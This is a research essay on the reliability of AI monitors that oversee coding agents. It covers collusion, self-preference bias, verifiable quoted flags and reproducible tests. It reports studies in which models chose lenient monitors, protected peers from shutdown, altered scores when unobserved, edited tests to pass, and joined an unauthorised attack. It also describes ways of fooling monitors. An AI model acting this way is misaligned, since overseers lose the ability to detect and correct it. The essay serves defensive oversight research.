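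Training reward resembles a wage only loosely. During training, software adjusts a model so that outputs that received a high reward become more likely. The model receives nothing it can spend, and its parameters usually stay fixed after training, so promising it a reward for what it flags has no effect. Unlike a human supervisor, who responds to his current contract, a deployed monitor acts on the dispositions it acquired in training.

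Choosing between monitors is more like hiring and firing. A company can compare several candidates and keep the one that finds the most misbehaviour, although reviewers tired of alarms may be tempted to keep the one that raises the fewest. The agent being monitored should have no say in the choice, unlike the factories in Gujarat, which could choose their own auditors. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) let models choose who would monitor them, and most of those that accepted monitoring systematically chose the most lenient monitor. Some played down their own misbehaviour and justified avoiding a human monitor by citing the AI monitor's efficiency.

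### Silence that nobody has to buy

In Tirole's model, a supervisor hides evidence because the agent makes it worth his while. A monitor could hide evidence without any payment if its behaviour gave some weight to the agent's interests. Suppose a flag would cost the agent L, and the monitor acts as if each unit of that loss cost it λ units of its own. A reward r for the flag then has to satisfy

r ≥ λL.

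If L is 8 and λ is one half, the reward has to be at least 4, as in the earlier example where half of every bribe was lost. But here the agent pays the monitor nothing, so the principal has no payment to intercept or make harder to pass. He has to raise the reward, reduce λ by retraining the monitor, or use a different monitor that gives the agent less weight.

Some models act as if λ were above zero. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where another model faced a threat such as shutdown. The researchers told each model only about its past interactions with that peer and never asked it to protect the peer. All eight sometimes did so, for example by introducing errors into their answers or disabling a shutdown process. They protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, though they protected cooperative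 ones more often. The highest rate was 99%, but typical rates were lower. The scenarios also made clear what would happen to the peer, which an ordinary monitoring job may not do.

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) looked for milder favours. They placed five models in seven working situations and recorded whether each showed apparent consideration for another model, for instance by giving up its place in a queue for computing time or comforting a subagent after an abusive code review. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards models of their own family (the same developer and product line), while Grok 4.3 was less considerate towards its own. Averaged across situations, a model's rate of consideration differed by at most 13 percentage points between its own family and others.

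A model that comforts another model may still report it. Cassel and colleagues say that nobody has established a link between such consideration and collusion by monitors. They do see a possible motive, since a model that treats surveillance or shutdown as harmful to other AI systems might shield them from both. They also cite the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers", and that some had sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques for the others. Those agents were fellow workers, not monitors, and they may have treated the group as a single self.

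### Leniency towards one's own work

A monitor may also go easy on an agent simply because the two are the same model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, keeping the action fixed and changing only how it appeared in the conversation. In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The researchers then ran the software's own tests to see which patches worked.

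When a model rated its own patches in a new conversation, where they were presented as material from a user, a randomly chosen working patch had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failing one (the AUROC). This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in a follow-up turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The ratings rose mainly for the failing patches.

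Security judgments shifted in the same direction. The researchers planted comments in code that told models to write something insecure, and kept the patches that followed the instruction. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after apparently leaking them itself.

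Telling a model outright that it had written the code made little difference. The code's place in the conversation mattered much more, so a company can avoid most of this bias by giving the monitor the transcript in a new conversation. A monitor like OpenAI's, which reviews sessions after they end, presumably works this way already. But a company that tests a self-monitoring agent only on other models' work could miss the bias, which was often weak or absent on such work.

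A new conversation does not remove every kind of favouritism. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests, and ran 5,685 tests to get the right answers. They measured how often each judge said a program had passed a test when the program had actually failed it. They divided the rate for the judge's own programs by its average rate for programs from unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 meant favouritism.

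Eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.78 and GPT-5 at about 20. The ratios of the other four, all from the Gemma and Qwen families, were statistically indistinguishable from 1. Despite its high ratio, GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time overall. Because no rate can exceed 100%, a ratio of about 20 means that GPT-5 wrongly passed at most about 5% of the tests that unrelated models failed.

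GPT-5 also writes better programs than most, so its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing programs that the 12 judges found similarly hard to assess. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the groups where it had failures to judge. But the ratio for GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, fell from about 6 to 1.1 in the hardest group, and 1.1 doesn't clearly indicate favouritism. Difficulty seems to explain part of the result for some models.

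On a simpler task, checking whether texts followed instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were only slightly above 1, and just two were statistically significant.

Other studies find that the bias depends on the task as well as the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. All four judges in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) favoured their own family's handling of customer complaints, but GPT-5 had the smallest bias there. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Qwen judge gave Qwen's outputs a win rate 2.78% lower than other judges did, while the Gemma and LLaMA judges favoured their own families by 3.80% and 2.63%.

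These three studies compare judges with one another, so they can't show which judge was right. They also measure which answers a judge prefers more than how well it watches for misconduct. A model that prefers its own way of talking to patients might still report that another model deleted a test, so the experiments with failing programs are better evidence about monitors.

### Shared mistakes

Two models can also fail to notice the same thing because they make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

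This makes a model too lenient when it judges its peers, because it marks a wrong answer correct if it gives the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar 39 models were to nine judge models, and had the judges grade the models' answers without an answer key. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher grades, even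 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. But the judges had to grade from their own knowledge, so mistakes they shared with the models they graded could produce much of the pattern without any preference. The researchers also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this holds for reading transcripts as well as answering exam questions, a company that buys its monitor from a different developer gets less independence than it might expect.

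### Telling collusion from error

Suppose a monitor does not flag a transcript in which a coding agent deleted a test. Perhaps the monitor overlooked the command, accepted the agent's mistaken claim that the test was faulty, or recognised the misbehaviour and did not report it. The company cannot tell which of these happened from the missing flag alone.

It can learn more by changing something that should not affect the verdict, such as the agent's name. If the monitor flags the deletion under one name but not the other, the monitor was able to find the deletion. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a similar contrast in the peer-preservation research. Models grading a peer sometimes appeared to grade accurately when they thought humans were watching, and altered the scores when they thought humans were not. Weakness doesn't explain that pattern,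 because a weak grader would be weak in both conditions.

Even so, proving that a monitor could have found the fault does not prove that it meant to hide it. The models that Khullar and colleagues tested recognised bad patches well in a new conversation, but the researchers think it very unlikely that the models were scheming. They warn that collusion-like failures can arise without scheming, so finding such a failure may not settle whether a model schemes.

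When a monitor fails to report harm, the remedy depends on the cause. A larger reward might overcome favouritism, but a monitor that shares the agent's blind spot needs different training or a different agent to monitor. The company doesn't need to diagnose the cause of a false flag, because a reviewer who can look up the evidence can dismiss it whether the monitor misread a harmless command or made up a harmful one. However, checkable flags don't help the reviewer find a deletion the monitor never mentioned.

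### Rewarding flags that survive a check

Suppose a developer trains a monitor on 100 transcripts, five of which contain misbehaviour. One version of the monitor reports only those five, and another also invents a finding in each of the other 95. If the developer's checks are always correct, the two versions earn the following total rewards.

| What the developer rewards | Reports only the five | Also invents 95 |
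|---|---|---|
| The suspicion score itself, from 0 to 1 | 5 | 100 |
| 1 for each flag that passes a check | 5 | 5 |
| 1 for each flag that passes, minus 0.25 for each that fails | 5 | −18.75 |

Rewarding high scores therefore trains the monitor to give everything a high score, just as an unconditional reward for soft findings led Tirole's supervisor to claim one every time. A reward for verified flags rewards the monitor for finding misbehaviour but not for inventing it, and with a small penalty for invented flags, the monitor loses by inventing them.

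Real checks make mistakes. With the penalty in the table, a flag that has a chance q of passing earns q − 0.25(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is above 0.2. More generally, with a reward R and a penalty P, flagging pays when

q > P/(R + P).

If the check wrongly passes 10% of invented flags, the monitor still loses by inventing them. If the check passes 30%, the monitor gains by inventing flags, and the developer needs a larger penalty or a better check. But a larger penalty also discourages the monitor from reporting real misbehaviour that it has only a modest chance of proving.

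The check also has to establish that the agent misbehaved, not only that the quoted line exists. Otherwise the monitor can earn a reward by quoting any line accurately. The error rate may not stay at 10%, because training reinforces any report that passes the check. If the checker mistakes certain harmless commands for misbehaviour, the monitor will learn to report those. The risk is probably greater when the checker is a model related to the monitor. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward without doing the task well.

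A developer can still train a monitor to give honest suspicion scores by rewarding accurate scores rather than high ones. Suppose the developer knows which training transcripts contain misbehaviour, and labels those y = 1 and the rest y = 0. It can then give a reward of 1 − (s − y)² for a score s. If the monitor's evidence supports a 0.3 chance of misbehaviour, a score of 0.3 gets an average reward of 0.79, while a score of 1 gets only 0.3. This method requires a result the principal can observe, as does the bet that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues offer their supervisor. On a new transcript, where the developer does not know the answer, the score is still soft evidence.

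### Where the analogy breaks down

Tirole's supervisor can refuse the job, so his contract has to be worth accepting. This limits how much of the supervisor's rewards the principal can recover by docking his pay for empty reports. A monitor cannot refuse, and its training reward is only a number in a calculation, so the developer can subtract any amount for an empty report without paying anyone to bear the risk. In this respect, rewarding evidence is easier for an AI developer than for Tirole's principal, but penalizing every empty report will still encourage false flags if flags are poorly checked.

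The developer doesn't know, however, what the monitor's behaviour will favour once training ends. Economists assume that a supervisor likes money, so they can calculate the reward needed to outbid a bribe. A developer has no comparable figure for λ. The consideration that Cassel and colleagues measured varied so much between situations that a figure from one might be useless in another. A monitor may also report faithfully on training transcripts and behave differently on the longer or stranger ones it is given later.

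Hiring a second supervisor is a weaker remedy for collusion when both supervisors are copies of the same model. In Kofman and Lawarrée's example, each supervisor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. But if two copies always make the same choice, neither can expose the other by being the only one to tell the truth. They can only earn 4 each by both lying or 0 each by both telling the truth.

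Copies also add little protection against honest mistakes. If two monitors each miss 20% of misbehaving cases independently, both miss only 4%, but if they always miss the same cases, both miss 20%. In practice the share missed by both will usually fall between these figures, since different prompts and randomness make even copies vary. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

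Finally, the principal designs the supervisor. A developer can clear the monitor's memory before each inspection, which no employer can do with a foreman, and can choose exactly what the monitor sees. This gives the developer more control than a buyer has over Asseyer's procurement officer, but the control is incomplete because a transcript's style can reveal its author. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference is correlated with a judge's ability to recognise its own output, and explicit knowledge of who had written an answer did not explain the bias of the medical judges. Removing the agent's name from a transcript is therefore worth doing but probably not enough, and a developer that trains the agent and the monitor on similar data creates part of the problem.

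## How can a monitor's flag be tied to lines in a transcript?

A developer who wants to reward only the flags that pass a check needs flags that contain something checkable. The output format the prompt requires largely determines whether they do.

### Four output formats

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested AI monitors with two main prompts in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. The shorter one requires only a "true" or "false" on whether a response contains misbehaviour. The longer one requires a category, a severity, a brief description and exact quotations. The suspicion score and the explanation in the monitor's own words fall between these two. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) prompted their monitors for a score from 0 to 1 in *Hodoscope*, which presents a tool for finding unusual behaviour among AI agents.

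| Format | Example | What a reader with the transcript can look up |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "True" | Nothing in particular |
| Suspicion score | 0.87 | Nothing in particular |
| Free-text rationale | "The agent seems to have tampered with the tests" | Whatever the text happens to mention |
| Structured report | Category, severity, description and exact quotations | The quotations |

In the scoring guide that Zhong and colleagues used, a score of 0.8 or above means clear evidence of cheating. A score of 0.9 is therefore a claim that the transcript contains clear evidence, but it doesn't identify the lines. A rationale is more helpful, although a paraphrase such as "tampered with the tests" could describe several lines of the transcript or none.

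*Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* has a stricter rule for quotations. In that study, models could report their own misbehaviour, and an outside judge (GPT-5) also examined each session. Both had to quote "an exact substring" of the session, without paraphrase, ellipses or edits. If the misbehaviour was spread over several passages, they had to choose the most telling one. Yang and colleagues' prompt allows several quotations, which suits cases where an agent reads a test in one message and writes code to fool it ten messages later.

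A quotation lets readers check only the part of the report it supports. Of the cases that models reported in the self-reporting study, the judge rated 478 as medium or high in severity, and the models described 474 of those as low. The models were much better at naming the type of misbehaviour. The judge's ratings are also opinions, but mistakes by both the judge and the models would be unlikely to all run in the same direction. A company can make severity easier to check by defining it by consequences, such as whether the agent's change reached the version of a program that customers use.

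A report can also contain an accurate quotation that does little to support its claim. In some of the study's sessions, the researchers planted a hint about the answer to a problem. If a model gave the hinted answer and wrote no reasoning, the judge had instructions to assume that the model had used the hint. The judge could then quote the answer, but the claim that the model had used the hint rested on that assumption.

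### One edited test, reported twice

An invented example shows what quotations add. A user asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in a program that totals invoices. One test checks that three items at 19.99 cost 59.97, but the program returns 59.96. Sixty messages later, the agent reports that all 12 tests pass.

Suppose the monitor returns "suspicion 87". The reviewer learns only which session to open. If he reads all sixty messages and finds nothing wrong, he can't tell whether he missed something or the score was wrong. Even if he finds a problem, he can't tell whether the score was based on it.

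Now suppose the monitor returns this flag instead.

| Part of the flag | Content | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Session 4417, message 31, characters 1 to 106 | Software looks it up |
| Quotation | `replace in tests/test_invoice.py: "assert total(3, 19.99) == 59.97" with "assert total(3, 19.99) == 59.96"` | Software compares it with the record |
| Result | Message 32: `1 replacement made` | Software compares it with the record |
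| Rule | The agent must not change a test unless the user asks it to | A person reads the user's request |
| Explanation | The agent changed the expected total so that the faulty program would pass | A person judges |
| Severity | High | A person judges |

The reviewer reads the command and the user's request, which did not mention changing tests. He multiplies 19.99 by 3, gets 59.97, and sees that the old test was right. He could also restore the old test and run it.

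The quotation has to cover the whole command. If a monitor quoted only characters 75 to 105 of the message, `assert total(3, 19.99) == 59.96`, the quotation would be accurate, but the reader would not see the name of the file or the line the agent replaced.

The result matters as well, because an agent can attempt an edit that fails. When Zhong and colleagues have a language model summarise agents' actions, they prompt it to check the result and never to describe a failed action as a success.

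### From the stored record to the reviewer

The procedure starts with a record that neither the agent nor the monitor can alter. Because a coding agent can edit files, the software that runs it should send every message to a separate machine where the agent has no write access. The monitor needs only read access.

A customer or regulator may also worry that the company itself has changed the record. The company can address this with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint that in practice no other text shares. It calculates each fingerprint from the new message and the previous fingerprint:

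hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ).

Here mᵢ is message number i, hᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. A change to message 31 would alter h₃₁ and every later fingerprint. If the company gives the last fingerprint to an auditor when the session ends, the auditor can later recalculate the chain from the transcript and check whether it ends in the same fingerprint. A match can't show that the record was complete or accurate in the first place.

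Even in a perfect record, what a line proves depends on what produced it. If the agent's closing message says "all 12 tests pass", the transcript proves only that the agent wrote those words. A line of test results usually comes from the program that runs the tests, but an agent can also print "12 passed" with a command that displays text. A monitor that cites output should also cite the command that produced it.

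Next, the software numbers the messages and gives the monitor the numbered text. The monitor can then return a message number and a quotation, and the software can find the quotation's position in that message. This is easier than having the monitor return exact character positions, because language models are unreliable at counting characters. If the quoted words occur twice in the message, the software can record both places.

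The match itself is simple. Let T be the stored text of the message the monitor named, and q the quotation. The quotation passes if, for some position a,

T[a … a + n − 1] = q,

where n is the length of q in characters. In the example, a is 1 and n is 106. No language model takes part in this comparison, so the monitor cannot talk its way past it, and anyone with the record can repeat it.

Exact matching will reject some genuine quotations, for instance when the monitor has changed a line break. *Document review & citations, end to end* documents a contract-review program that addresses this by checking quotations in stages. The program first compares each quotation with the source byte for byte, then passes any that fail to further checks. It records which stage accepted each quotation and does not store those that fail every stage.

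A company should be careful about copying this for monitoring. Ignoring spaces is harmless in most prose, but in Python code, spaces at the start of a line can change what a program does. A check that tolerated one wrong character would accept 59.97 in place of 59.96, which is the only difference between the honest test and the altered one. It also seems better to keep the failures than to discard them, because a monitor that often misquotes is probably unreliable in other ways.

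Once a quotation has passed, the reviewer needs to see the complete message it came from, the messages on either side and the user's original request. The software should choose this surrounding text, because a biased monitor that chose it could mislead the reviewer with authentic extracts, like the manager in Cont's example who picks the files an auditor will see.

Finally, the flag names a rule that the company wrote before the session, and a human reviewer decides whether the agent broke it. Without a fixed rule, the monitor could describe almost any unusual line as misbehaviour, and the reviewer would have nothing to compare the line with.

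### What current transcript tools provide

Several tools for analysing transcripts already carry out part of this procedure. Docent, made by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, uses language models to judge agents' transcripts. By default, the judges return a label, "match" or "no match", and an explanation with citations. According to Transluce's guide to the judges, Docent's web interface turns the citations into links, so a reader can go straight from a claim to the passage it cites.

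A user can also give a Docent judge only part of a transcript, such as the last five messages. Transluce's *Reading Steps* explains that the messages keep their original numbers, so citations still point to the right places in the full transcript.

Inspect Scout, another transcript-analysis tool, numbers whole messages. According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, the monitoring model cites a message by its number, and the software turns the number into a reference to the original. Meridian Labs' *Custom Scanners* shows a result that stores the model's answer and explanation with these references. *Running Scout Scans* describes how METR runs Scout across many evaluations to look for reward hacking, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and broken test environments.

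Because the software fetches the original message, a Scout citation can't misquote it. But the model can still cite the wrong message, such as 13 instead of 31, and the software will accept the reference. If the monitor supplies both a number and a quotation, the software can catch this mistake, because the quoted words will usually be missing from the wrong message. An agent might also try to confuse the monitor by writing a line that looks like a new numbered message in which the user grants permission. The same check helps here, because the real message with that number would not contain those words.

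Whole messages are also large units, since one message can contain hundreds of lines of code. Anthropic's citation feature for documents divides text into sentences, and its Claude models can cite nothing smaller than a sentence. Developers can also supply their own blocks of text, so a company could make each line of a transcript a block.

Scout leaves out system messages by default. These usually contain the operator's standing instructions to the agent, which may include permission to update tests. Without them, a monitor could flag an authorised edit even though it cites the right lines. Users can change this setting, and can also leave out the agent's reasoning or tool calls.

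Long transcripts create a similar problem. Scout divides them into segments short enough for the monitoring model, which reads each one separately. The message numbers continue from one segment to the next, so the citations stay correct. But the model may misjudge message 400 because it hasn't seen the user's request in message 1, and a reviewer who checks only the cited message could make the same mistake.

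Scout can also search for text without a language model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of searching an agent's messages for "password", "secret" and "token". Everyone who runs this search on the same transcripts gets the same matches, but most will be harmless, especially for "token", which is also the name for the pieces of text that language models process. Meridian Labs suggests running a keyword search first, which takes little compute, and passing the matches to a language model.

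In its guide to transcript analysis, UK AISI advises researchers to look for concrete signals they can locate in a transcript, and to validate a subset of the results after the first run. Validation is necessary even when every citation works, because a working link shows only that the cited text exists.

### What a matching quotation leaves open

Suppose the user in the invoice example had written that prices would now be rounded down and that the tests should reflect this. Message 31 would be the same and the quotation would still match it, but the agent would have done what the user wanted.

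A reader who knows more about the task can also judge the same line differently. In one session examined by Zhong and colleagues, an agent used the command `git log` to look through a program's history, where it could find the official solution to its task. When they showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model called it "a routine investigation step". When they described the known trick of copying solutions from the history, the model recognised the action as a problem. This is a single case, and the second prompt nearly gave the model the answer. Still, the command was quoted accurately both times, so checking it against the transcript again could not have shown which verdict was right.

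A company can reduce the room for judgment by writing stricter rules. Zhong and colleagues used a rule that software could apply on its own. An action counted as cheating if the agent used a particular editing command on a file in a tests folder or with a name starting with "test_". The rule matched 297 of 26,375 actions in sessions from ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks. The researchers could treat every such edit as cheating because agents can pass these tasks only by cheating.

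Programmers routinely change tests, so the same rule would flag many of them for doing ordinary work. It would also miss an agent that altered a test with a different command, or that wrote special code to pass the tests without changing them. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a rigid rule cannot easily cover the other kinds of cheating. A rule that needs no judgment produces very hard evidence, but often of something that only roughly matches misbehaviour.

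A company might use a second language model to decide whether a quotation supports the monitor's claim, but this makes part of the check soft again. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested language models that check citations in research reports and found that models with similar overall accuracy scores differed substantially in their false positives and false negatives. A company that trains its monitor on the second model's verdicts therefore needs to know which kind of mistake that model tends to make.

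### Counts and motives in the Hugging Face attack

METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack contains both hard and soft evidence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

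The figure of 70,000 is hard evidence for anyone with the stored messages, because they can count them again. The figure of 700 is slightly softer, because it depends on what counts as joining. Two people might disagree about whether to include an agent that only tested a technique for the others, but they could list the agents they disagreed about and look at what each had done. A newspaper reader without the records has to trust METR for both figures.

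METR also concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers. This is an interpretation, so "seemed" is appropriate. Two investigators could agree on what every message said and still disagree about the motive, since an agent that wants the answers also has reason to study the scoring. Quotations can make one reading more plausible, especially if many agents independently wrote about the scoring program, but a reader still can't look up the motive in the transcript.

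Agents often state a reason for an action in their written reasoning. Quoting that reason shows what the agent wrote, which may not be why it acted. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* cites earlier research in which models' reasoning left out factors that had influenced their answers. It also cites evidence that training can teach models to obscure their reasoning, even when the training rewards only the final output.

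The study's experiments show how hard it is to test a stated reason. When the models chose an AI monitor over a human one, they cited efficiency, which their instructions had not mentioned. The researchers then offered them an AI monitor and three human ones, described as junior, senior and lead. Among the humans, the models chose the junior most often and the lead almost never. The researchers conclude that leniency was the real reason. They may be right, but the models would make much the same choices if they were trying not to waste a senior person's time.

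An agent's written reasoning is more convincing when it matches something the agent did. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent wrote that it had seen a test fail when the program received the same input repeatedly, and that it had added code to pass that particular test without affecting other outputs. A reviewer can compare this account with the code. If the code does treat repeated inputs differently, the reviewer has good evidence that the agent was catering to the test, even though its explanation may have left other things out.

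## How can a flag be backed by a test that others can rerun?

A quotation shows what an agent did, but the reader still has to judge whether the action was wrong. Such judgments can vary: the same model judged the same `git log` command in two different ways. A reproducible test leaves the reader less to judge. If a monitor claims that a program only appears to work, a reviewer can run the program on new inputs to check. The reviewer still has to trust the test procedure, but doesn't need to rely on the monitor's reading of the code. A manager who cannot read code can also understand the result.

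### From an accusation to a test

Supervisors and monitors have to state a charge of cheating as a specific prediction before anyone can test it. "The agent cheated" is too vague, but a few correct answers to new inputs would refute the claim that "the program works only on the inputs in the visible tests."

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, give an exact definition for claims about programs. Let A be the program under suspicion and A* a program known to be correct. A counterexample is an input x* that the task allows and for which

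A(x*) ≠ A*(x*).

Both conditions matter. A program that fails on a negative price isn't faulty if the task rules out negative prices.

The monitor then has to supply the exact version of the agent's program, the inputs, and a description of the environment, including the versions of any other software involved. It should write as little of the test as possible, because a monitor that wrote the whole test could make it report a failure for every program. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, the model writes only a short program that prints an input. Separate software checks that the input is allowed and compares the two outputs.

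The reviewer runs the test in a clean copy of the environment, since the agent may have left behind altered files that change the result. If results vary between runs, he has to repeat it. A fault that appears in a share p of runs has a chance of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

of appearing at least once in n runs. For a fault that appears one time in five, that is 89% in ten runs and 99% in twenty. The monitor should therefore predict how often the program will fail as well as how.

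Finally, the reviewer puts an honest solution through the same test. If that fails too, the problem probably lies in the test.

### A discount for two customers

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent for a program that takes 10% off every order of 100 euros or more. The agent can see three tests, for orders of 80, 100 and 250 euros. It writes a program that returns 90 for an order of 100, 225 for an order of 250, and the full price for any other order. All three tests pass.

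The monitor predicts that the program will give no discount on any other order. The reviewer tries four amounts of his own. For comparison, the last column shows a program that rounds discounted prices to whole euros because of an honest mistake.

| Order | In the visible tests? | Correct price | Agent's program | Honest program with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Yes | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 | Yes | 90 | 90 | 90 |
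| 250 | Yes | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| 60 | No | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 120 | No | 108 | 120 | 108 |
| 300 | No | 270 | 300 | 270 |
| 125.50 | No | 112.95 | 125.50 | 113 |

The order of 60 doesn't help distinguish the two programs, because no discount is due. Both programs get the order of 125.50 wrong, but that doesn't show that either agent cheated. The orders of 120 and 300 do distinguish the programs, because the honest agent's program applies the discount and the other does not.

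A monitor could make the honest program look like a cheat by reporting only the order of 125.50. It can't do this if the reviewer picks the amounts after the monitor has made its prediction. Even then, the test proves only that the program recognises two particular orders. That is strong evidence of hard-coding, but the program might be a placeholder that the agent forgot to finish.

### Points for a crash, none for a description

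Software security has the best-developed rules for this kind of proof. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. The organisers had planted most of the flaws in copies of real open-source programs.

AIxCC's scoring guide for the final (2025) lists what each kind of submission could earn. The table leaves out bonuses for linking related submissions.

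| Submission | Most points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A written report of a flaw the system found | 0 | None |
| A verdict on whether a report from the organisers is correct | 1 | The verdict is right |
| An input that demonstrates a flaw | 2 | The crash reproduces reliably |
| A repair | 6 | The program still works, and no known demonstration of the flaw still crashes it |

A description of a fault did not count without an input that made the program crash, and the crash had to come from a fault in the program itself, not just in the test equipment. The organisers checked each repair against the demonstrations from every team as well as their own, so a team could not pass by blocking only the input it had found.

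Failed claims reduced a team's score. If r is the share of a team's submissions on a task that were accurate, the organisers multiplied its points for that task by

1 − (1 − r)⁴.

A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its score, while a team that was right 50% of the time lost 6% and one that was right 20% of the time lost 41%. Resubmitting a working demonstration did not count as inaccurate, but only the latest version scored, and it received fewer points the later it arrived.

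Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final and found that penalties for inaccuracy decided second place. Theori earned more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but lost 16.3 and finished third, with 210.7 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4.

Three teams, including Theori, submitted some repairs for flaws they could not demonstrate. They had the three largest penalties (16.3, 13.5 and 1.1 points), while none of the other four teams lost more than 0.6. This fits the idea that unsupported claims are less reliable, but these repairs may not explain the whole difference, because Theori's system also revised some of its verdicts on reports and the rules counted each abandoned verdict as inaccurate. The teams treated such repairs as risky, limiting their number and delaying them, in one case until half of the time had passed.

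According to MeriTalk, the finalists identified 77% of the flaws and repaired 61%, at an average cost of $152 per task. Detecting the flaws did not always require advanced AI. Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary fuzzer, which runs a program on many automatically varied inputs, could expose 34 of the 63 planted flaws under ideal conditions.

A crash is also unusually easy to recognise. A repair is harder to judge because it can pass every automatic check and still be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues had two people review each AI-written repair in their follow-up experiments. The reviews took two person-weeks.

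### Invented bugs at curl

The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, had to check reports of security flaws by hand. They began paying for these reports in 2019, and by July 2025 had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine ones. In *Death by a thousand slops*, curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), complained that by then about 20% of the year's reports were "AI slop", worthless text written by AI, and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities.

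The project ended the payments in January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". An invented flaw was unlikely to survive the maintainers' check, but sending one took almost no effort, so even a slim chance of a reward made it worthwhile.

According to LWN, Stenberg banned people who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. He also tried public shaming, which only partly worked. When he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it.

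Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had risen to 15–16%, at least as high as in 2024. Removing the payments probably helped, but the AI tools had also improved and the project had changed its reporting platform, so it is hard to say which mattered most. These rates combine reports with and without a working demonstration, so they don't show how much a demonstration improves a report's chances of being confirmed.

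By May, Stenberg was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and spending nearly all his days on them. The reports had improved and were long and detailed, but he still had to verify each claim. Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026* quotes an announcement that the project would handle no vulnerability reports that month. DARPA's organisers had software to reject claims that didn't reproduce, which takes much less work than having a maintainer read them.

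### Finding an input that breaks a program

A monitor can back a flag with a test only if it can find an input that exposes the fault. Language models were poor at this in early 2025. Sinha and colleagues collected 324 subtly wrong programs from the competition site Codeforces and asked models for a counterexample to each. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found one for less than 9% of the programs, although its competition rating implied that it could solve about 48% of the problems itself. Giving it the correct solution or letting it run code barely helped.

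When the researchers told models to search for a counterexample by comparing the suspect program with a simple solution of their own, 35% of attempts ended in a false counterexample. In 86% of those cases, the model's own solution was wrong. A monitor that tests a program against its own solution may therefore flag a correct program.

Models have since become much better. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, gave models programs of unknown quality and asked for a verdict, an explanation and, for most suspected faults, a counterexample. Without running any code, Claude Opus 4.8 found a valid counterexample for 76% of the faulty programs, and the best model did so for 82%.

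The change is clearest for programs whose faults the standard tests had missed. In the 2025 study, the two best models broke about 4% of these. In the newer study, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67% and the best model 77%. The studies used problems from different competitions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

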